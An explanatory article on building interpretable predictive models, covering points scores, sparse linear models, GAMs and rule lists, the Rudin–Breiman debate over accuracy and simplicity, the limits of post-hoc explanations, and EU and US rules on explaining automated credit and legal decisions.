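# Building predictive models that can be read directly

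## What makes a model readable by construction

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Some predictive models have a form that a person can read, such as a short table of points, a few if-then rules, or one curve for each input. Others, including large neural networks, make so many intertwined calculations that nobody can follow them, so their users need separate methods to infer afterwards how they work. Researchers call models with a readable form inherently or intrinsically interpretable, glass-box, or interpretable by design. Such models are older than machine learning. In the 1920s, sociologists added up points by hand to predict which prisoners would break parole.

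### A prediction as a sum

A model's features are the facts it takes as input, such as age or the number of past arrests. To build the model, an analyst collects cases with known outcomes, called training data, and uses a fitting procedure to adjust the model's numbers until its predictions come close to those outcomes. A flexible model can match its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly, because it has fitted chance patterns in the sample. The analyst therefore keeps other cases back as test data. In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of four model types, Räz (2024) treats this as the crucial part of the set-up and holds that a model generalises well if it performs well on samples not used to construct it.

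A common test score for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (a patient who came back) above a random negative one (a patient who did not). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends on who is in the test data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) mention an example from fertility medicine in which many "obvious" cases had inflated a reported AUC.

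A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. The sum can be any number, while a probability p has to lie between 0 and 1, so the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression, sets the sum equal to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the β's are the weights, and β₀ is the baseline. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, and negative values to less than that. Take an invented model of hospital readmission with three yes-or-no features, applied to a patient for whom all three hold:

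| Step | Contribution | Running log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| Two or more admissions last year | +0.9 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Lives with a carer | −0.4 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| Discharged with ten or more medicines | +0.7 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

A reader can check every step by eye. A nurse who knows that the carer has just moved out can remove the −0.4 and get log-odds of −0.6, which is a probability of 0.35. The one trap is treating equal steps in log-odds as equal steps in probability. The +0.9 raises this patient's probability from 0.10 to 0.21, but it would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.71.

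### Opaque models and explanations added afterwards

Suppose a neural network with a million weights had returned 0.27 for the same patient. Nobody could check the figure by working through the weights, but an analyst could fit a second, simpler model to the network's outputs and report that past admissions seem to matter most. That report is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists other varieties, including generated text, maps of the image regions that most affect the output, and examples of similar past cases. These explanations are attractive because they leave the opaque model and its accuracy unchanged.

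The weakness of these explanations is fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that fidelity cannot be perfect, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions but calculate them differently. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions of a recidivism model (one that predicts re-arrest) with a rule about race, even if the original never used race. The sum in the table does not have this problem, because it is the model's own calculation.

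A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Publishing every weight of a deep network would not make the network interpretable. However, COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and whether a person could follow even a published version depends on what counts as following a model.

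### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates three things that people may have in mind when they call a model transparent.

The strictest criterion is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A rule list for recidivism that Rudin presents meets this easily. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

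A model is *decomposable* if each of its parts (every input, number and calculation) has an intuitive meaning of its own. A weight of +0.9 on "two or more admissions last year" has such a meaning, but the same weight on "component 17", a blend of forty measurements, does not. Models with heavily engineered or anonymous features are therefore not decomposable, however short they are.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the fitting procedure rather than the finished model. Fitting a linear model provably converges to a unique solution under ordinary conditions. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks.

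The common readable models meet these conditions to different degrees. A decision tree (see the table below) is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a contribution from each feature, as a linear model does, but replaces each fixed weight with a curve called the feature's shape function.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
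|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 terms | Yes | Yes, if the features mean something | Yes |
| Linear, 4,000 terms | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, given enough data |
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | In part: simple steps, usually no guarantee of the best tree |
| GAM | Roughly, with few curves and the plots to hand | Yes, one curve at a time | Largely, for the classical fitting methods |
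| Deep neural network | No | Seldom, beyond the raw inputs | No |

The 4,000-term model shows why the distinction matters. At ten seconds a term, a person would need about eleven hours to work out one prediction, and nobody could keep the whole model in mind. But each weight is still, as in the five-term model, the change in log-odds when that feature goes up by one unit and the others stay fixed. An auditor can therefore look up how the model treats age, but needs a computer to find out what it will predict for a given applicant. Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

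A decision tree can be large and still take little work to follow for a single prediction. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten questions to reach any of them, so a person can trace one case in a minute without understanding the whole tree. As Räz observes, small trees can be easy to grasp even when the data have a great many features, because a reader can ignore every feature on which the tree never splits. The same is true of sparse linear models, which give most features a weight of zero.

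In a GAM, a reader finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age curve, reads off its contribution, does the same for every other feature and adds up the contributions. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses age to show why a curve is useful. The risk of re-offending falls with age and then levels off, which a curve can follow but a linear model can't, because its score has to change with age at one constant rate. Each curve can still be read on its own because the model is additive, so changing one input while the others stay fixed changes the output by the same amount whatever the others are. A purely additive model misses interactions, which are joint effects of two features that their separate effects fail to capture.

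Later authors have used Lipton's scheme a little loosely. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the senses, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't seem to hold in every case, because a three-question tree over anonymous components is easy to run by hand even though none of its parts means anything. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods, gives each method one primary sense. It classes linear models and explainable boosting machines (GAMs built from many small decision trees) as decomposable, and decision trees as simulatable. These labels are adequate for families of models, but a particular fitted model can fail to match its family's label, as the 1,024-endpoint tree does.

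### Constraints on form, and a dispute over a word

Rudin and colleagues define the whole class in another way. An interpretable model obeys a set of constraints, chosen for the domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the task of building one as an optimisation problem. Among the models f in some family, find the one that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

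The loss measures the errors on the n training cases zᵢ. The penalty might count the terms in the model, and C sets how much extra error the analyst will accept to remove one term. The constraint is a hard requirement, for instance that the predicted risk never fall as the number of past strokes rises, or that the prediction be a sum of one-feature curves. The right choice for each of these depends on the subject. Keeping the number of terms small usually helps with a table of patient records, but it doesn't help with photographs, because people would learn nothing from a classifier that used only five pixels.

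An advantage of this definition is that a computer can enforce it. It does not guarantee that anyone will understand the result, and Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution may still not be interpretable enough to use. The definition also includes models that satisfy only a light constraint. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, in which a person can understand the whole calculation, from partially interpretable ones, and they generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data.

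Researchers disagree about whether "interpretability" names any one thing. Lipton found that papers used the word in different and sometimes incompatible senses, as if everyone agreed on its meaning, and asked that anyone claiming interpretability define it first. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan goes further, arguing that the word and its relatives lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is in many cases only a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan would rather have people pursue those ends directly, using whatever method works.

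Räz accepts that interpretability is not a uniform concept but denies that this makes it empty. People grasp a linear model from the bottom up, because its behaviour at one point holds everywhere. They grasp a tree from the top down, starting with how it divides up the cases, because its behaviour in one region can't be inferred from its behaviour in another. Interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets bigger, as single-feature effects become less regular, and as interactions become more complex. Improving one of these can worsen another. For example, a GAM allows almost any curve but no interactions, while a small tree allows interactions among several features, but only very simple ones. Räz compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where methods differ from theorem to theorem but a reader can still check whether a given proof works.

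Räz seems right on the narrow point that, for a particular fitted model, one can state quite exactly whether a person can run it, read one part of it, or predict the effect of a change. Another form of Krishnan's objection still holds, because none of these abilities shows that the model is fair or that its use is justified.

Below, a "readable model" is one whose fitted structure shows a person how inputs become a prediction. Such a model must at least be decomposable. Simulatability is a stronger form of decomposability, which points tables and short rule lists achieve but many GAMs do not. Understanding the fitting procedure helps, but it does not make a model readable. A readable model also need not be true to the world. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak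 immunity, though either weight would be easy to read.

### From parole points to the Occam dilemma

The history *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) traces the field back more than 200 years to regression, and dates rule-based machine learning to the 1960s. Points scores appeared between the two. In 1923 Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates on items that seemed to predict success and calculating the risk of violation at each score, and Ernest Burgess did so in 1928. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons, sorted them on 21 items such as type of offence and number of associates, and gave a man one point for each item that placed him in a group with a violation rate below the overall rate. Points counted in a man's favour, although Rudin describes them as raising the predicted risk. In Burgess's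 published table, whose rows add up to 1,000 men, 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 to 21 points violated parole, against 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

Critics soon objected that giving every item one point ignored the fact that some items were more informative than others. In 1931, George Vold scored Minnesota cases with and without weights and found that both methods ranked the men in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later showed that 12 items predicted as efficiently as the original 21. The tables also became less accurate over time. Among 1,108 Illinois parolees of 1939 and 1940, violation rates were about 13 percent below those projected by the state's 1938 table, an error that readers could not have detected from the table itself.

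Physicians adopted the same form and, according to Rudin, have developed hundreds of scoring systems. People built all of these using their own judgement, perhaps with some tabulation. Methods for fitting flexible readable models to data came later. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) replaced each term βⱼxⱼ in the logistic formula given earlier with a smooth function sⱼ(xⱼ) whose shape is fitted to the data. Related additive methods had appeared in 1981 and 1985, the latter from Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman.

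Breiman (2001) made the best-known case against simple models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, writing that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 varied trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition data set the forest cut the test error from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a diabetes data set only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards, which is roughly the approach of post-hoc explanation.

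Rudin replied 24 years later that the conflict is not general. In Rudin's reading, Breiman used "simple" to mean linear models and the trees of CART, a 1984 procedure that Breiman co-authored and that chooses splits by rule of thumb without searching for the best small tree. Rudin also argues against the dilemma using Breiman's own observation that many different models often have nearly the same error on a data set. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories. If there are that many good models, Rudin argues, some of them are likely to be simple.

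## Deciding whether a model has to be readable

Finding an accurate readable model takes time, even when one probably exists, so a builder may reasonably ask why it is worth the effort. Rudin says people need to understand a model mainly when they will use it for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, or when its builders have to find out why it goes wrong. Most arguments for readability develop one of these reasons, though some of them support only something narrower, such as using fewer inputs or publishing the model.

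### What an imperfect explanation is worth

The fidelity argument is that no post-hoc explanation can match an opaque model everywhere, but this doesn't settle how useful a close match is. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases. Because the explanation is wrong on the other 10%, Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

The conclusion about the model seems too strong. People can base their trust in a model on its record on test data, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has explained the model. An analyst can also check for disagreements by running both models on a particular applicant and comparing the answers.

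An explanation can agree with a model 90% of the time and still be wrong about the decisions that people ask about. If a lender's model refuses one applicant in ten, the "explanation" that it approves everybody reaches 90% agreement but is wrong about every refusal. An explanation can also agree with a model while relying on different features, which has caused trouble in practice. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly, and that the journalists mistook a feature of their own model for a feature of COMPAS.

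An explanation can also be correct but leave out nearly everything. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that influence a network's output, often do this. In an example that Rudin reproduces, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph. They show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it.

Partial explanations can still be useful, and the fidelity argument doesn't apply to all of them. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the result. For instance, an applicant might have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the changed application, so the explanation can be exactly true of the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, often because of facts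 that are not in the database. For example, one applicant could easily pay off $1,000, while another could more easily find a guarantor. This is a fair objection to treating one counterfactual as the explanation. An applicant can still learn something from it about what to do next, but an auditor would learn almost nothing about how the lender treats young applicants in general.

Rudin suggests calling approximate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations." These names suit the approximations, which can show a pattern in a model's outputs but are poor evidence of how the model reached a particular decision unless someone has checked them against the model itself.

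### Finding faults

Suppose an explanation of an opaque loan model shows long employment counting against applicants. The model may have learned this from bad data, or the explanation may wrongly attribute an effect of age to employment. Rudin points out that the analyst therefore has to troubleshoot two models, the loan model and its explanation, rather than just a readable one.

Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. In a better-known case, a readable model of pneumonia showed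 that asthma appeared to lower patients' risk of death. Both cases show that readable models help people find faults, but not by how much, because neither included a comparison team that tried to debug an opaque model on the same data.

Analysts find faults in opaque models too. In another of Rudin's examples, researchers noticed that their neural network for chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of equipment rather than anything medical. Rudin comments that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", nobody could have missed the problem. Rudin thus concedes that a rough post-hoc explanation can catch a crude fault, such as a network reading a label in the corner of the picture. It is less likely to catch a fault in how the model combines sensible features, because an odd result there could equally be an error in the explanation.

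### Facts outside the data, and errors within them

People who use a prediction often know something that the model does not take into account. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the COMPAS score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, and argues that they would see it at once if the model were transparent.

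A published list of inputs would solve that particular problem, even for a neural network. Deciding how far to adjust the score is harder. A judge who raises the risk because of a violent charge may be counting the same thing twice if the model has already added points for earlier violent offences. With a points table, the judge can see those points and allow for them, much as the nurse in the earlier readmission example could remove the −0.4 for living with a carer. With an opaque model, the judge can't tell how much of the charge the score already reflects. But even a points table has no weight for a fact that its builders never measured, so the judge still has to guess how much to adjust for it.

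Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. People type in many of COMPAS's 130 or more entries by hand. Suppose that each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 130 are right is 0.99^130, or about 0.27, so about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. (Rudin says more than one form in two.) With 20 entries, about 18% of forms would contain a mistake, and with three entries, about 3%. If errors cluster, for example because a tired clerk makes several on one form, fewer forms are affected but those forms have more errors. According to Rudin, typing errors in COMPAS seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions, so two people with identical histories may be treated differently.

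This is an argument for models with few inputs more than for readable ones. A neural network with three inputs would have the same 3% of faulty forms, and a published linear model with 130 inputs would have the same 73%. A mistake in one entry of 130 may also matter less than a mistake in one of three, since each entry in a long form usually has less weight. Readability helps later, because a defendant who can see which entries produced the score can check those first.

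### The case for opaque models

The most serious argument against requiring readable models is that people need models that work, and can establish by testing that a model works without knowing how. The philosopher Alex John London and the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm have both defended opaque models in this way. There is a precedent in medicine, where doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators judge new drugs mainly by trials of their effects. If an opaque model missed five tumours in a hundred and a readable one missed eight, most patients would presumably choose the opaque one. Krishnan's position, that interpretability is usually only a means to other ends, also supports this argument. Philosophers disagree about a similar question in science. Räz reports that Emily Sullivan considers the present understanding of machine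 learning models sufficient for using them to learn about the world, a view that Räz and Claus Beisbart have challenged.

The precedent supports relying on a model only under conditions like those in which it was tested. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the data it receives. Rudin notes that accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, an opaque model from the company BreezoMeter, which Google used, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. A readable model might also have failed, but outsiders could have looked for the reason. Rudin expects that nobody outside BreezoMeter will ever learn why its model failed.

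Testing is most convincing where conditions are stable and the true outcome is known soon, as with a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. It is less convincing where the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as when a lender refuses applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid. Reliability on average is also little help to a person who believes their own case is one of the errors. Räz points out that people have to know what a model predicts about them before they can challenge it.

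Readable models also take more work. Constraints such as a limit on the number of terms make a model harder to fit, in the worst case much harder, and someone who knows the subject has to choose sensible constraints. Rudin accepts this, and agrees that an opaque method is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete, but argues that in high-stakes decisions the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a bail score used on thousands of people, but less so for a small charity deciding which donors to telephone. Rudin also concedes that many organisations have no analysts with the necessary training.

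Another worry is that a simple form may exclude patterns that an opaque model would capture. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might capture it too. Whether it does depends on the builder's skill and on whether people can follow the pattern at all. Rudin's broader claim, that a readable model need not be less accurate, has to be tested by measurement.

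Some defenders of secrecy argue that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy, and publishing it encourages them to do so. This argument holds for features that cause the outcome, such as existing debt, but not for features that are only signs of it. If a tax office flags returns with suspiciously round expenses and publishes the rule, cheats will claim $1,013 instead of $1,000 to avoid being flagged. Such an office has good reason to keep its model from the public but not from its own staff, who would still get most of the benefits described above if the model were readable.

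Rudin considers trade secrets the most serious obstacle, and the only one that needs a policy solution. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a model that fits on a card. A free list of three rules already predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary model, on data from one Florida county. The company also has weak incentives to be careful, because it doesn't suffer when a typing error keeps a prisoner in jail.

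### Two proposals for policy

The stronger of two mandates that Rudin suggests would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to make sure that no such readable model exists, and selling an opaque one when it does could count as a kind of false advertising. To make up for lost licence fees, developers could receive a lump sum for a readable model and release it to the public. Rudin expects this arrangement to appeal to academics and charitable foundations, but admits that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that would have benefited society.

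The words "exists" and "same" are hard to apply. Failing to find a good readable model does not prove that there is none, and a rival may find one a year after the opaque model goes into use. Two models with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 on a few hundred test cases may differ only by chance, so a regulator would have to decide how to compare models and how small a difference counts as "same".

The weaker mandate avoids most of this. An organisation could deploy an opaque model but would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justified the loss of transparency. But a company selling an opaque model has a motive to fit the readable alternative badly. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep companies careful, which seems optimistic unless outsiders can get the data and fit readable models themselves.

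### What the law requires in 2026

None of the main EU and US rules on automated decisions, credit and bank models requires a readable model or contains either of Rudin's mandates. Several require explanations, and some require those explanations to be accurate, which gives readable models a practical advantage.

Of the EU laws that cover automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied the longest. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

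The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) partly answered this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer had a good credit score. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

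Under the ruling summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate, but this is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Rudin finds insufficient. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

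An opaque model can therefore still be lawful under the GDPR, and using a readable one is not enough to comply. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that reproduces the model's results using different features. A company with a short points table could mostly comply by filling in the customer's own points, while a company with a neural network would first have to show that its explanation of the network was accurate.

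The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many used in credit, employment, education and law enforcement. According to *Article 13*, an official summary from the European Commission, builders must design these systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that deploy them to understand the output and use it appropriately. They must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. A builder could meet these duties with a readable model, but the summary does not rule out an opaque model with good documentation.

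These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Some other "transparency" duties, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026), but they mostly require companies to disclose that they are using AI.

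Article 86 of the Act is closer to the GDPR. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Its starting date is unclear. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that takes effect only in December 2027. The article also gives companies no detailed instructions, according to a manual that the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote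 for an Austrian ministry, and the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) has asked the EU for guidelines on what makes an explanation meaningful.

American credit law is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns somebody down must give the specific principal reasons. According to the text reproduced by BankersOnline, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

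The commentary does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons, but it describes two that will do. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
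| Missed payments | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |

The letter would give missed payments and length of residence as the main reasons. The procedure works for any model that adds up a separate score for each factor. An opaque model usually has no such scores, so the lender must first use a post-hoc method to divide the prediction among the inputs. Different methods can divide it differently, and the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the result.

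In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation and its commentary still apply to every lender, whatever model it uses. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 concern other matters, such as removing the test for practices that discriminate in effect but not in intent.

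In April 2026, three federal agencies loosened the guidance on model risk for American banks, replacing the version that the Federal Reserve and another regulator had issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, but it does not ask banks to avoid complex models. For models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, it suggests that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. Comparison with a readable model would come close to Rudin's weaker mandate, except that the bank would not have to perform it or publish the result. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It does not cover generative AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national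 banks, announced plans for a separate request for information on how banks use AI.

### Questions for a builder

The law mostly leaves the choice open, so a builder has to decide case by case, starting with the stakes. Ordinary testing is probably enough when a wrong prediction does little harm and the true outcome is soon known, as when a shop forecasts next week's sales. But if a wrong prediction could deprive somebody of a loan, their liberty or their health, the builder should at least try to fit a readable model before settling for an opaque one, especially if the decision prevents anyone from learning the true outcome.

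Whether a readable model is likely to succeed depends partly on the kind of data. Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of past admissions. It is weaker for photographs, sound and free text, where individual raw inputs mean little. Rudin recommends fitting an opaque model as well to find out what accuracy is achievable. A builder with a table can do this and see how far the readable model falls short.

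The builder also has to know who will read the model and what for. Räz lists builders, users, the people whom decisions affect, and policymakers as having an interest in what a model does, and they need different things from it:

| Reader | Purpose | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Find faults in the data or the model | Every part open to inspection, even if there are many parts |
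| Nurse or judge | Combine the prediction with other facts | A calculation short enough to follow during the decision |
| Applicant or defendant | Correct an error or contest the result | The contributions in their own case, and the data behind them |
| Auditor or regulator | Check how the model treats groups of people | The whole model, and test results for each group |

How readable a model must be depends on who will use it. A nurse on a night shift can't work with forty curves on a screen, though an analyst can. An applicant may need only a counterfactual that somebody has checked against the model. If the builder can't name anyone who will read the model, making it readable will probably achieve little, and the effort would be better spent on testing.

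## Fitting a sparse linear model, a points score or a short rule list

Someone who wants a readable model for a table of data can start with a linear model with few features, a points score, or a short list of if-then rules. Adding a term or rule nearly always improves the fit to the training data a little, even when it only captures chance patterns. The fitting procedure therefore has to reject improvements that are too small to justify a longer model.

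### Putting a price on length

The usual way is to charge for each term. For rules and trees, Rudin writes the task as finding the model f that minimises

(fraction of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ · size(f)

The size is the number of rules in a list or endpoints in a tree. This objective is a special case of the earlier formula with a loss and an interpretability penalty. The builder chooses λ (lambda), the extra training error they will accept to make the model one rule or endpoint smaller. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included.

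Suppose that a list of 3 rules misclassifies 34% of the cases and a list of 12 rules misclassifies 31%:

| List | Training error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rules | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.349 |
| 12 rules | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.346 |

The short list has the lower penalized error at λ = 0.01, and the long one does at λ = 0.003. The nine extra rules reduce error by three percentage points in total, or a third of a point each, so the two lists tie at a λ of about 0.0033.

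Whether a third of a point is worth a rule depends on who will read the list. The builder can check that the improvement is real, usually by cross-validation, which means dividing the data into, say, ten parts ("folds"), fitting the model on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until every fold has been tested on. If the 12-rule list does no better than the 3-rule list on the test folds, there is no reason to use the longer one. A builder can also skip λ and set a maximum size, such as five features. Doctors or judges will probably find a size limit easier to discuss than a penalty.

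### Sparse linear models

Ordinary logistic regression gives almost every feature a nonzero weight. The best-known way to get zeros is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It minimises

loss + γ · (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₙ|)

The loss for logistic regression is the average of −log(q) over the training cases, where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. A case contributes 0.11 to this average's sum when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The builder chooses γ (gamma), which sets the penalty on the size of the weights, not on their number.

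The difference is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and the loss is squared error. The lasso then moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. A limit on the number of nonzero weights removes the smallest ones and leaves the others alone. With a shift of 0.5, or a limit of two features:

| Weight without any penalty | After the lasso | With at most two nonzero weights |
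|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods drop the third feature, but the lasso also shrinks the first feature's weight by a quarter and the second's by more than half. Some shrinkage can be useful when data are scarce, because large weights are often partly due to chance. But a very short model needs a heavy penalty. In *FasterRisk*, a paper on fitting points scores, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) argue that this biases the remaining weights so much that the model fits noticeably worse. An analyst can restore those weights by refitting the remaining features without the penalty, but the model still uses the features that the lasso chose while it was shrinking the weights.

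The lasso is popular because it is quick to fit. The function it minimizes is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can follow the slope down to the minimum. A limit on the number of features gives no slope to follow, because each feature is either in the model or out of it. There are 2.1 million ways to choose 5 features from 50, and 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100.

Liu and colleagues use a beam search to avoid trying every combination of features. It finds the ten best models with one feature, tries adding every other feature to each of them, keeps the ten best models with two features, and continues up to the size limit. The search relies on a good model with five features containing a good model with four, so it can miss features that are useful only together.

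With either method, a weight of zero does not show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, because the model may be using a correlated feature instead.

### Why rounding spoils a points score

A points score needs whole-number weights, but getting them by rounding the weights of a fitted logistic regression can erase the effect of useful features. For example, suppose a model has a baseline of −1 and three yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 0.4. A person with none of the features has log-odds of −1, or a probability of 0.27, and a person with all three has log-odds of 0.2, or a probability of 0.55. Rounding turns all three weights into 0, so everybody gets a probability of 0.27.

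Multiplying the weights before rounding them solves this problem, but the probabilities can be too extreme if the analyst then treats the score as log-odds. For example, multiplying everything by 5 makes the baseline −5 and each feature worth exactly 2 points, which keeps the ranking right. A person with all three features scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 when treated as log-odds, while a person with no features gets less than 0.01.

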